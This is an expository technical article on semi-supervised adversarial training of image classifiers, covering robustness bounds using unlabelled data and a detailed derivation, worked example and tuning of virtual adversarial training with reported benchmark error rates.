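# Semi-supervised adversarial training: using unlabelled data to make a classifier's predictions stable

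## What unlabelled samples can teach a classifier

Semi-supervised adversarial training is a way to train a classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images into categories, so that small changes to an input do not change its answer. "Semi-supervised" means that only some of the training samples have a label, the correct category recorded by a person. "Adversarial" means that training includes the small changes most likely to mislead the classifier. The method works because checking whether a classifier gives two nearly identical images the same answer does not require knowing the right answer. This is useful because labelling images takes time and money, while unlabelled images are easy to collect in bulk.

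Researchers have used unlabelled data to make classifiers' predictions stable, both to raise accuracy on ordinary inputs when labels are scarce and to make classifiers resist adversarial attacks. A method that achieves one of these goals can fail completely at the other.

### Classifiers, perturbations and accuracy

A classifier takes an input x and returns a probability pθ(y | x) for each class y, where θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. For an image, x is the list of pixel values. The prediction f(x) is the class with the highest probability. A labelled sample is a pair (x, y), and an unlabelled sample is x alone. According to *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Ouali, Hudelot and Tami, 2020), typically 1 to 10% of the samples are labelled.

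Most of the experiments use three image collections. MNIST contains 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains colour photographs of the digits on houses, with 73,257 in its main training set. CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all in colour and 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks.

A network that classifies ordinary photographs almost perfectly can fail on adversarial examples, which are copies altered in ways no person would notice. Researchers limit the size of the alteration by choosing a norm to measure it and a perturbation radius ε as the maximum. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest shift in any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. On CIFAR-10 the usual ℓ∞ radius is 8/255, or about 0.031, which lets each pixel value move by at most 8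 on a scale from 0 to 255. An image has 3,072 such values, so shifting all of them by the full 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of 1.74. A common ℓ2 radius of 0.5 rules out shifts that large across the whole image, but it lets an attacker concentrate the permitted change in a few pixels.

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under the strongest attack tried within the perturbation radius, so a better attack could later lower the figure. Certified accuracy is the share for which the prediction is correct and is proven not to change under any perturbation within the radius. Each corresponding error is one minus the accuracy.

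Accuracy registers only whether the top class has changed. Training needs a finer measure, and most of the methods use the KL divergence between two probability distributions p and q:

D(p, q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Suppose the clean prediction is 90% cat and 10% dog, and a perturbation changes it to 60% cat and 40% dog. The answer is still "cat", but the divergence is 0.23. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.31, so the order matters.

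### Adversarial training with labels

The supervised method came first. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one optimisation problem inside another:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here L is the ordinary training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The inner maximisation attacks the network by searching for the allowed perturbation δ that makes the loss largest. The outer minimisation trains the network by adjusting the weights to make this worst-case loss small.

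No formula gives the worst δ for a neural network, so Mądry and colleagues searched for it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random point within the radius. At each step, it computes how the loss responds to each pixel, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has left the allowed range. On CIFAR-10 they took 7 steps of size 2 within a radius of 8, then updated the weights on the perturbed image and its true label.

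The resulting network had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy when trained on ordinary images alone. Robust accuracy varied with the attack, from 56.1% under a single-step attack to 44.5% under a stronger one that Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) ran on the released model in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*

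On its own training images, though, the network withstood almost every attack. Its predictions had become stable around those 50,000 images, and this stability did not carry over to new ones. The obvious remedy is to train on more images, but it is less clear whether they need labels.

### The part of robust error that needs no label

Suppose an attack succeeds on the sample (x, y), so that some x′ within ε of x has f(x′) ≠ y. Either the classifier was already wrong on x, or it was right on x and the perturbation changed its prediction. Therefore

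robust error ≤ clean error + P( some x′ within ε of x has f(x′) ≠ f(x) )

The probability on the right, which Uesato and colleagues call the smoothness loss, does not include the label y, so estimating it requires only unlabelled images, the model and an attack. In training, a differentiable penalty such as the KL divergence replaces it.

The bound is loose because it counts an input twice if the input is both misclassified and unstable. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) removed the double counting by defining a "boundary error" that covers only inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, the surface where the prediction switches. Robust error then exactly equals clean error plus boundary error. But computing boundary error requires labels to identify which inputs the classifier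 gets right, so the looser bound is the useful one for unlabelled data.

The network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean error of 12.7% and a robust error of 54.2%. The 41.5-point gap consists of images that the network classified correctly until they were perturbed. The smoothness loss, which needs no labels, was therefore at least 41.5 points, more than three times the clean error, so most of the room for improvement lay in reducing it.

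Perturbations still cause more of the error under attack than mistakes on clean inputs do, though both have shrunk. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 98 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with a standard set of attacks. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the models' mean clean accuracy is 87.49% and their mean robust accuracy is 53.44%. The most robust model has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, so it loses 6.4 points to clean error and another 18.3 to perturbation.

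*Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) extended the bound to learning from n labelled samples. With high probability, robust error is at most the smoothness loss, plus the classifier's error on those n samples, plus a margin that depends on n and on how flexible the family of models is. The last two terms are the standard bound on clean error, so in this analysis labels are needed only for ordinary classification.

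The theorem's smoothness loss is an average over all inputs that could occur, but training uses only a finite set. The 2017 network was stable on its training images but unstable on test images, and the same can happen if the unlabelled set is too small.

Stability alone doesn't make a classifier useful. A classifier that answers "cat" to every image has a smoothness loss of zero. Mądry and colleagues saw this problem even with labels. When they trained small networks against PGD, some predicted the same class for every input, although the same networks could learn to classify ordinary images. The supervised loss has to be strong enough, and the network large enough, to prevent this.

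### The assumption about nearby inputs

Penalising a classifier for changing its prediction helps only where the true class stays the same, so semi-supervised learning relies on assumptions about which inputs share a class. The smoothness assumption is that two inputs close together in a dense region share a class. The cluster assumption is that inputs in the same cluster share a class, so the decision boundary should run through the sparse regions between clusters. Labels can then spread to unlabelled images. If a labelled image is close to an unlabelled one, and that one is close to another, all three should belong to the same class.

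Training against small perturbations requires only that every point within ε of an input has the same class as that input. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked this by finding, for each training image, the nearest training image with a different label. If the closest such pair is more than 2ε apart, the regions within ε of training images from different classes don't overlap.

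| Dataset | Usual ℓ∞ radius ε | Closest pair with different labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |

The SVHN figure holds after three faulty examples are removed, including a duplicated image with conflicting labels. Yang and colleagues also proved that when classes lie at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is correct on every input under every perturbation up to r. It assigns each point to the class with the closest member. A point moved by at most r is still within r of its own class and, by the triangle inequality, at least r from any other. The proof doesn't provide a way to train this classifier, because the construction uses the full extent of each class and a training set contains only samples.

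The measurement also covers only images in the datasets, while an attack produces new ones. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the attacked CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best model, and found that some no longer matched their original labels. From this small study, they estimated that human accuracy under such attacks levels off near 90%. The assumption therefore seems to hold for most, but not all, CIFAR-10 images at the standard radius.

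Zhang and colleagues give a simple example in which inputs are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, the class alternates every 0.1, and ε, the largest change allowed to an input, is also 0.1. A classifier that learns the ten bands has a clean error of zero, but its robust error is 100% because every point lies within 0.1 of a band's edge. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a clean error and a robust error of 50%. A strong smoothness penalty pushes training towards this constant answer. Unlabelled samples cannot help because they are spread evenly along the line, with no gaps between the classes.

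Real data can come close to this case. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) reports learning tasks on which unlabelled data had no effect on performance, and Ouali and colleagues warn that a classifier can get worse when the assumption does not fit the problem.

### One objective with three open choices

Nearly all the methods minimise some version of the same quantity:

L(θ) = L_sup(θ) + λ · average over x of D( t(x), pθ(· | x̃) )

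L_sup is the loss on the labelled samples. In the other term, x̃ is a perturbed version of x, t(x) is the target that the perturbed prediction should match, and D is a divergence, usually KL. The weight λ sets how much stability matters relative to fitting the labels. The average covers the unlabelled samples and often the labelled inputs too, with their labels ignored. The formula does not specify the perturbation, the target or the source of the unlabelled data.

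Random noise is the perturbation that takes the least computation to generate. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) presents a method of the same name (VAT) that instead estimates the direction in which the prediction is most sensitive. A PGD attack searches more thoroughly but takes more computation. Adversarial dropout perturbs the network rather than the input, by switching off selected hidden units.

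An online target is the model's own current prediction on the clean input. Miyato and colleagues think of it as a "virtual" label, hence the name of their method. The training step treats the target as a constant, so that the perturbed prediction moves towards the clean one rather than the reverse. Training recomputes the target as the model improves.

A fixed target is a pseudo-label, a label that an already trained model assigns to an unlabelled sample. Pseudo-labels come from self-training, the earliest form of semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on the labelled samples, uses it to label the rest, then trains again on all of them. Robust self-training uses adversarial training in the final round. The same formula applies here. When the target puts all its probability on one class ŷ, the KL divergence reduces to −log pθ(ŷ | x̃), the ordinary classification loss with the pseudo-label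 in place of a true label. A wrong pseudo-label stays wrong throughout the final round, whereas an online target can become more or less accurate as training continues.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, noticed that Zhang and colleagues write the KL divergence with the perturbed prediction first in their paper but put the clean prediction first in their released code.

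An easy way to get unlabelled images is to discard most of the labels in a labelled dataset, which guarantees that the images belong to the classifier's classes. Images from the web are far more plentiful, but many belong to none of those classes.

### Two aims that need separate tests

From about 2015 to 2018, work on this objective mostly aimed for high accuracy on unperturbed images using few labels. Experimenters hid most of the labels in a dataset such as SVHN or CIFAR-10, trained on what remained, and counted mistakes on unperturbed test images. Miyato and colleagues, for example, used perturbations to move the decision boundary out of crowded regions, which is useful even if nobody attacks the finished classifier. This line of work continues in *CoVar* (2026), a paper on choosing which pseudo-labels to trust, which tests on CIFAR-10 with as few as 4 labelled images per class.

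In 2019 four groups, including those of Carmon, Uesato and Zhai, independently studied how unlabelled data could improve robust accuracy. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (2025) calls this approach "semi-supervised adversarial training" and credits Carmon and colleagues with introducing it. Its starting point differs from that of earlier work. Carmon and colleagues argue that the labelled data already yield an accurate classifier, but not a stable one. The classifier's pseudo-labels are therefore good enough to use, and the unlabelled images have to provide something other than better predictions on ordinary inputs.

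Training for robustness also requires a stronger attack. Miyato and colleagues approximate the worst perturbation in a single step, which is adequate for clean accuracy. Uesato and colleagues keep the same divergence but use an iterative PGD attack instead, because earlier work had found strong attacks essential for robustness.

Self-training on unlabelled data can produce a classifier that is accurate on clean images but not stable under attack. Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10 and applied ordinary self-training, with pseudo-labels but no perturbations. The classifier reached 96.4% accuracy on clean images and 0% under a PGD attack at radius 8/255.

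## How virtual adversarial training computes its perturbation

Virtual adversarial training (VAT) uses the perturbation within an ℓ2 radius ε that most changes the model's prediction. This perturbation is difficult to find with little computation. An attack on a labelled image can follow the gradient of the loss, but without a label, VAT has to use the change in the prediction, whose gradient is zero at the clean input. VAT therefore relies on second derivatives.

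### The smoothness term and its virtual label

For each input x, Miyato and colleagues define a quantity called local distributional smoothness (LDS):

LDS(x, θ) = D( pθ̂(· | x), pθ(· | x + r*) )

r* = the r with ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε that maximises D( pθ̂(· | x), pθ̂(· | x + r) )

D is the KL divergence. The symbol θ̂ stands for the weights at the current training step, treated as constants, while θ stands for the same weights treated as variables that training can adjust. The two have equal values, so the distinction affects only the gradient. Despite the name, a large LDS means the prediction is not smooth around x.

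The ideal target would be the true distribution of labels given x, which is unknown for an unlabelled input. Miyato and colleagues substitute the model's current prediction, and argue that it should be close to the truth when there are many labelled samples. This argument is weakest early in training and when there are few labels, which is when semi-supervised learning is most useful. The "virtual" label is the whole predicted distribution, not just the top class.

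The full objective is the general one, with LDS averaged over all labelled and unlabelled inputs as the stability term. Miyato and colleagues write the term's weight as α instead of λ, and they fixed it at 1 in their benchmark experiments.

"Virtual Adversarial Training: A Regularization Method for Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning" illustrates the method on a synthetic problem with 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in a plane. Early in training, the decision boundary ran through the clusters. Local distributional smoothness (LDS), which measures how much the prediction changes under the perturbation, was high for the points beside the boundary. Reducing LDS there pushed the boundary out of the clusters, until the classifier gave the points in each cluster the same label as the few labelled points in it.

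*Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method and also compares LDS with the common practice of penalising large weights. For linear regression with noise variance σ², the LDS penalty is ε²‖θ‖² / 2σ², which has the same form as an ℓ2 penalty on the weights. If we rewrite the model so that each coefficient is the cube of a parameter, the LDS penalty still applies to the coefficients and favours the same model as before, but a weight penalty would apply to the new parameters and favour a different one. In a deep network, the effect of one layer's weights depends on all the other layers, so it is hard to predict what a weight penalty does to the output, whereas LDS measures the output directly.

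### What changed between the 2015 and 2017 papers

The computation stayed almost the same between the 2015 and 2017 papers, but the definition of LDS changed, which can confuse anyone who reads both. The 2015 paper defined LDS as the negative of the divergence, so a high value meant a smooth model and training maximised it. The 2017 paper defines LDS as the divergence itself, which training minimises. One passage in the 2017 paper still follows the old convention, describing the VAT-trained network's penalty on MNIST as higher than the baseline's and concluding that the network is smoother.

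The second change is to the target distribution. The 2015 definition used the adjustable weights θ in both distributions, but Miyato and colleagues froze the target when they computed the gradient because the resulting networks did better on new data. The 2017 paper uses the frozen weights θ̂ in the definition, so the formula matches what the program does.

The 2017 paper also adds a comparison with random perturbations, an examination of the perturbed images, and an extra penalty, called entropy minimisation, that pushes the model towards confident predictions. The 2015 experiments used only fully connected networks, on synthetic data, MNIST, a shrunken version of SVHN, and NORB, a set of greyscale photographs of objects. The 2017 experiments added convolutional networks and CIFAR-10.

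### From a zero gradient to an eigenvector

For a fixed input x and fixed weights, let D(r) be the divergence between the predictions at x and at x + r. With no perturbation, the two predictions are equal, so D(0) = 0. Since a divergence is never negative, r = 0 is a minimum, so the gradient of D is zero there.

In supervised adversarial training, the label is known and the loss usually has a nonzero gradient g at x, so a single step gives the perturbation r = ε g / ‖g‖. The gradient of D at x is zero, so it gives no direction for the step.

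The next term in the Taylor expansion does. For small r,

D(r) ≈ ½ rᵀHr

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of D with respect to r at r = 0. The approximation assumes that the prediction is a twice-differentiable function of the input near x.

H is symmetric and, because r = 0 is a minimum, none of its eigenvalues is negative. Call them μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0, with unit eigenvectors u₁, u₂ and so on. If r has components c₁, c₂, … along these eigenvectors, then

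rᵀHr = μ₁c₁² + μ₂c₂² + …

The squared components can sum to at most ε². The largest total comes from putting the whole length along u₁, so

r* ≈ ε u₁ and D(r*) ≈ ½ ε² μ₁

To second order, then, VAT penalises the top eigenvalue of H at every input.

H also has a simple explicit form. As *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (2018) points out, it is the Fisher information matrix of the input:

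H = Σₖ pₖ qₖqₖᵀ

Here pₖ is the probability of class k, and qₖ is the gradient of log pₖ with respect to the input. Because the probabilities always sum to one, the vectors pₖqₖ sum to zero, so H has at most K − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, where K is the number of classes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input dimensions and ten possible classes, so at most nine independent directions affect the divergence to second order. A small step along any of the remaining 3,063 or more leaves the prediction almost unchanged.

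### Finding the eigenvector without building the matrix

For a CIFAR-10 image, H has about 9.4 million entries, and the time to compute its eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of input values. Training would have to repeat this computation for every image at every step. Miyato and colleagues avoid it with two standard numerical techniques.

Power iteration finds the top eigenvector, u₁, by starting from a random vector d of length 1 and repeatedly replacing it with Hd / ‖Hd‖. Each multiplication by H scales the component of d along u₁ by μ₁, the component along u₂ by μ₂, and so on. Because μ₁ is the largest eigenvalue, the component along u₁ grows fastest and d turns towards u₁. This fails only if the starting vector is exactly perpendicular to u₁, which almost never happens with a random draw.

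Power iteration needs the product Hd but not H itself, and a finite difference supplies the product. H describes how the gradient of D changes as r moves away from zero. Moving a tiny distance ξ along d changes the gradient from zero to ∇D(ξd), so

Hd ≈ ∇D(ξd) / ξ

Ordinary backpropagation computes the gradient on the right. Rescaling to length 1 then cancels the division by ξ. After one iteration, the perturbation is

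r = ε g / ‖g‖, where g = ∇D(ξd)

This formula resembles the supervised one, except that it uses the gradient at a point slightly away from x. Miyato and colleagues set ξ to 10⁻⁶. They noted in 2015 that an exact method for computing Hd existed but was awkward to program in some deep learning frameworks of the time.

### A two-dimensional example

We can check the computation by hand on a logistic model with two inputs, where the probability of class 1 is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−wᵀx − b)). In this example, the weights are w = (3, 4) and p = 0.8 at the input x.

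The gradients of the two log-probabilities are q₁ = (1 − p)w = 0.2w and q₀ = −pw = −0.8w. Putting them into the formula for H gives

H = (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64) wwᵀ = 0.16 wwᵀ

The rows of this matrix are (1.44, 1.92) and (1.92, 2.56). Its only nonzero eigenvalue is 0.16 × ‖w‖² = 0.16 × 25 = 4, and the eigenvector is w / ‖w‖ = (0.6, 0.8).

If power iteration starts from d = (1, 0), the product Hd is (1.44, 1.92). Dividing by its length, 2.4, gives (0.6, 0.8). One iteration finds the eigenvector exactly because, with two classes, H has only one eigenvector direction with a nonzero eigenvalue. Starting from (0.8, −0.6) would fail because that vector is perpendicular to w, which makes Hd zero.

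With ε = 0.1, the perturbation is r = (0.06, 0.08), and the second-order estimate of the divergence is ½ × 4 × 0.01 = 0.020. The exact divergence is 0.018 for r and 0.022 for the opposite perturbation, (−0.06, −0.08).

The two sides differ because one leads towards the decision boundary and the other leads away from it. Adding (0.06, 0.08) raises p from 0.80 to 0.87, and subtracting it lowers p to 0.71. The boundary, where p = 0.5, is about 0.28 away from x. Larger values of ε widen the difference:

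| ε | Second-order estimate | Exact divergence, away from the boundary | Exact divergence, towards the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.022 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 0.78 | 2.42 |

At ε = 0.5, the perturbation towards the boundary lowers p to 0.25, which changes the predicted class. The opposite perturbation only makes the model more confident, raising p to 0.98.

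The example also shows why LDS was highest beside the boundary in the synthetic problem. For a logistic model, the top eigenvalue is p(1 − p)‖w‖². With these weights, it is 6.25 at p = 0.5, 4 at p = 0.8 and about 0.25 at p = 0.99, so points where the model is confident contribute little to the penalty.

### The random start decides the sign

The expression ½ rᵀHr has the same value for r and −r, so the second-order approximation cannot show which side has the larger divergence. The random start d determines which side power iteration finds. In the example, any d that makes an acute angle with w leads to (0.6, 0.8), the side with the smaller divergence, and any d that makes an obtuse angle leads to (−0.6, −0.8). Each happens half the time. More iterations do not change the sign, because each one multiplies the component along u₁ by a positive eigenvalue.

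A label would determine the direction of the perturbation. If x belongs to class 1, the gradient of the loss at x is −0.2w, which points towards the boundary.

Kim, Choi and Kim (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training*, drew attention to the problem and proposed computing the divergence on both sides and keeping the larger. For logistic regression, they proved that when ε is small enough, the larger divergence is always on the side of the boundary. The gap between the sides, for p above 0.5, is approximately

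⅓ p(1 − p)(2p − 1) ε³ ‖w‖³

which is 0.004 in the example, in agreement with the exact figures of 0.022 and 0.018. The gap grows with the cube of ε and the penalty only with its square, so the sign matters more at larger radii.

In a deep network, however, the direction of greatest change may point away from the boundary if the class probabilities rise and fall irregularly around x. Kim and colleagues argue that the VAT penalty reduces this problem as training goes on by flattening the irregularities. They trained MNIST classifiers with and without the penalty and moved images along the direction each classifier was most sensitive to. The moved images looked like mixtures of two digits for classifiers trained with the penalty, but still looked like the originals for those trained without it.

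Shadow, a semi-supervised learning library from Sandia National Laboratories, applies a similar check by default. According to its documentation, the original VAT program has none. The original method worked without it, probably because training draws a new random start each time an image is used, so both sides are penalised over many passes. Kim and colleagues report that choosing the sign helped, but their main accuracy table does not show how much, because the method it compares with VAT also trains on artificial samples near the boundary.

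### The algorithm for one mini-batch

A training step with one power iteration runs as follows.

1. Draw a small batch of labelled samples for the supervised loss and a second batch from all the inputs, labelled and unlabelled, for the penalty. For semi-supervised MNIST in 2017, the batches held 64 and 256 samples.
2. For each x in the second batch, compute the clean prediction pθ̂(· | x) and treat it as a constant.
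3. Draw a random vector with independent Gaussian entries and divide it by its length to get d.
4. Compute the divergence between the predictions at x and at x + ξd, and backpropagate to the input to get g = ∇D(ξd).
5. Set r = ε g / ‖g‖ and treat it as a constant. For more than one iteration, first set d = g / ‖g‖ and repeat step 4 as often as required.
6. Compute the divergence between the clean prediction from step 2 and the prediction pθ(· | x + r), and average it over the batch.
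7. Multiply this average by α, add the supervised loss, and update θ along the gradient of the sum.

The algorithm printed in the 2017 VAT paper contains a mistake. Its normalisation step, r = g / ‖g‖, omits the factor ε, which the derivation a few lines earlier includes. Followed literally, the algorithm produces a perturbation of length 1 whatever the value of ε. In *vat tf*, the code released with the paper, the training command for CIFAR-10 without image augmentation sets ε to 10. With that setting, the perturbation would be a tenth of the intended length, and the penalty would be a hundred times too weak if the second-order approximation held at these lengths.

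Other versions include the factor ε. The 2015 algorithm returns εd, and Ouali and colleagues also use ε in their summary of the method, though they measure the final penalty with squared error instead of the KL divergence. Shadow and the adversarial attack library CleverHans both multiply by ε after normalising.

ξ must be small for the finite difference to approximate Hd, but if it is too small, rounding errors distort the result. In the logistic example, moving 10⁻⁶ along (1, 0) changes p by about 4.8 × 10⁻⁷. Neighbouring single-precision numbers near 0.8 are about 0.6 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so the change spans only about eight of them. In a network with many classes, rounding errors of this size could point g in the wrong direction, and a still smaller ξ could round g to zero. CleverHans keeps the original 10⁻⁶ as its default. Shadow uses 1.0 and can optionally warn when a perturbation is too short.

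### Why training ignores how r depends on the weights

The perturbation r depends on the model's weights, so a complete derivative of the penalty would include how r changes with them. VAT instead treats r as a fixed vector in step 5.

Miyato and colleagues tried the complete derivative in 2015, but the part passing through the perturbation r was "quite volatile", and they could not get effective regularisation with it. Leaving it out gave smoother models that did better on new data. In their 2017 paper, they add that this part takes a lot of computation and makes the gradient noisier.

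If r were the exact maximiser, leaving out this part of the gradient would make no difference. A small change in the weights would turn r slightly, but at a maximum a small turn does not change the divergence to first order. In the logistic example, the divergence depends on r only through wᵀr, and because r lies along w, turning it by a small angle barely changes wᵀr. When r is approximate, the omitted part is generally not zero, but it depends on the random start, so including it adds noise to the update.

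Programs do this with a "stop-gradient" instruction, which makes backpropagation treat a computed value as a constant. CleverHans applies it to the perturbation. A VAT program from Idiap, a Swiss research institute, applies it to both the perturbation and the clean prediction, as the 2017 definition requires.

### How many iterations are enough

Let K be the number of power iterations. With K = 0, the perturbation is random noise of length ε. Miyato and colleagues compared larger values on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels and no image augmentation:

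| K | Test error on clean images |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14.18% (± 0.38) |
| 2 | 14.19% (± 0.16) |
| 4 | 14.25% (± 0.18) |

The standard deviations over repeated runs, shown in brackets, are larger than the differences between the rows. Measured smoothness also changed substantially from K = 0 to K = 1 and hardly changed after that, both in this experiment and in supervised training on MNIST. In the 2015 experiments on synthetic data, additional iterations also had little effect.

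The first iteration matters so much because H has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions therefore lies almost entirely in the subspace where the prediction barely changes. Since no eigenvalue is larger than μ₁, random noise of length ε produces on average at most 9/3,072, or about 0.3%, of the maximum second-order divergence. The first multiplication by H removes every component in that subspace, leaving a mixture of at most nine directions that all affect the prediction.

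Further iterations only improve the mixture, each multiplying the ratio of the u₂ component to the u₁ component by μ₂/μ₁. Suppose only two eigenvalues matter, 4 and 2, and the random start has equal components along both eigenvectors. After one iteration, rᵀHr / ε² is 3.6, or 90% of the maximum of 4, and after two it is 3.88. With an unlucky start, where the component along u₁ is only a tenth of the starting vector's length, one iteration reaches just 2.08, and VAT mostly penalises the u₂ direction.

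Miyato and colleagues concluded from the success of K = 1 that μ₁ must be much larger than μ₂ in their experiments. That would explain the result, but they did not report measuring the eigenvalues. The calculation above suggests that one iteration can work well even when μ₁/μ₂ is modest. One iteration can also pick different directions on different visits to the same image, so training eventually penalises sensitivity along several of them.

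Miyato and colleagues also warned that the largest eigenvalue is not guaranteed to be much larger than the others, and that K = 1 might not be enough for another dataset or model. The risk is greatest when several eigenvalues are close together, which is more likely with many classes than with two. *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) uses the same procedure to find the most disruptive image transformation instead of change in pixel values. It keeps a single iteration based on Miyato and colleagues' report, without checking that one is enough, although the eigenvalues for transformations could be distributed quite differently.

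When the number of classes is small, it is possible to avoid the question by computing the eigenvector directly. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, calculate the gradient qₖ for every class and build a small matrix with one row and one column per class, whose entries are

Bⱼₖ = √(pⱼpₖ) qⱼᵀqₖ

This matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as H. If b is its top eigenvector, then the top eigenvector of H points along Σₖ √pₖ bₖqₖ. For CIFAR-10, this means finding the top eigenvector of a 10 × 10 matrix instead of a 3,072 × 3,072 one. The calculation needs no random start or ξ, but it does need a separate gradient for each class.

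Wei and colleagues use this direction in supervised training, but VAT could use it too, because finding it requires no labels. They then keep only the sign of each entry and move every pixel value by ε. This is a further approximation, because the top eigenvector is the best direction for an ℓ2 radius but not necessarily for an ℓ∞ one. Their algorithm also does not compare the eigenvector with its opposite, so even an exact eigenvector can point away from the decision boundary.

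## Tuning virtual adversarial training and what it gains in accuracy

VAT has two hyperparameters to set, the perturbation radius ε and the penalty weight α. In 2017, tuning ε alone brought the test error on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels down to about 14%, compared with 16.55% for the best earlier method under the same conditions. A careful comparison in 2018 confirmed that VAT works, but also showed that unlabelled data had helped less than many papers reported. Methods that train on heavily distorted images have since overtaken VAT on clean accuracy.

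### The radius and the weight

When ε is small, the weighted penalty at an input is about ½αε²μ₁, where μ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian H. The penalty then depends on α and ε only through the product αε², so doubling ε has the same effect as quadrupling α, and tuning one while holding the other fixed is enough.

This stops working at larger radii. In the earlier logistic example, doubling ε from 0.5 to 1.0 should quadruple the divergence, but the exact divergence grows by a factor of 3.6 on the side towards the boundary and only 2.6 on the other side. A larger ε also brings more distant inputs into the penalty, while a larger α only penalises the same changes more heavily. Miyato and colleagues therefore recommend searching for the best pair of ε and α when ε is large.

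On MNIST with all the labels, they varied α at radii ε of 1, 2 and 3, found that α = 1 worked best, and kept that value in every later benchmark. They advise tuning ε first.

After a large automated search, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, settled on different values, with a maximum weight of 0.3 and ε = 6.0 on CIFAR-10 and ε = 1.0 on SVHN. They attributed the difference in ε to how each dataset's pixel values are normalised, so a radius that works on one dataset may be useless on another. They also raised the weight gradually from zero over the first 200,000 of 500,000 updates, which limits the penalty's influence while the model's predictions are still poor targets.

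### The best radius nearly destroys the image

Miyato and colleagues trained models with a range of radii and looked at the perturbed images each model produced. At small radii, people could hardly distinguish them from the originals. At the radius with the best validation result on CIFAR-10, the images were "on the verge of total corruption".

Beyond that point, accuracy fell. Miyato and colleagues call this over-regularisation, where training goes towards making predictions stable across images that look like nothing in the dataset. If ε is large enough for a perturbed image to reach another class, the penalty also conflicts with the labels.

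Robustness tests use far smaller perturbations, which people barely notice. The radii can't be compared directly because Miyato and colleagues whitened the CIFAR-10 images, which removes the correlations between pixel values, gives every direction the same variance, and so changes the distances between images. The appearance of the perturbed images is a better guide, and at the ε that gives the best clean accuracy, it casts doubt on the assumption that a perturbation leaves the true class unchanged. VAT probably still works because the decision boundary can end up where data are sparse even if some of the perturbed images are meaningless.

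### Error rates in the 2017 experiments

For MNIST, Miyato and colleagues used 100 labelled images, 58,900 unlabelled ones and another 1,000 labelled images to choose ε. The network was fully connected and had no information about which pixels were neighbours. VAT reached a test error of 1.36%, against 6.81% for training with random perturbations. The same architecture had an error of 1.11% when trained on the full labelled set without a smoothness penalty, so VAT made up for nearly all of the missing labels. With 1,000 labels the errors were much closer, at 1.27% for VAT and 1.58% for random perturbations. A method based on a generative network, which learns to produce artificial images, did better than VAT with 100 labels, reaching an error of 0.93%.

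The experiments on SVHN and CIFAR-10 used two convolutional networks, one small and one large, and each experiment was repeated three times with different labelled images. The test errors were as follows.

| Training method | Network | SVHN, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random perturbations | Small | 8.41% | 18.56% |
| VAT | Small | 6.83% | 14.87% |
| VAT | Large | 5.77% | 14.18% |
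| VAT and entropy minimisation | Large | 4.28% | 13.15% |
| VAT, with augmentation | Large | 5.42% | 11.36% |
| VAT and entropy minimisation, with augmentation | Large | 3.86% | 10.55% |

Augmentation here means training on slightly shifted copies of the images and, for CIFAR-10, mirrored ones. It lowered VAT's error on CIFAR-10 by 2.8 points, which suggests that VAT and augmentation help the network in partly different ways. The best earlier error with augmentation was 11.29%, slightly better than VAT without the entropy term, from a method that also rotated, stretched and sheared the images.

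VAT helps less when labels are plentiful. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, it reduced the error from 6.67% to 5.81%.

### What entropy minimisation adds

Entropy minimisation adds a second penalty that needs no labels:

average over x of −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

The sum is the entropy of the prediction, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes are equally likely. A prediction of 60% cat and 40% dog has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90% cat and 10% dog has 0.33. Training the model to reduce this penalty makes its predictions more confident.

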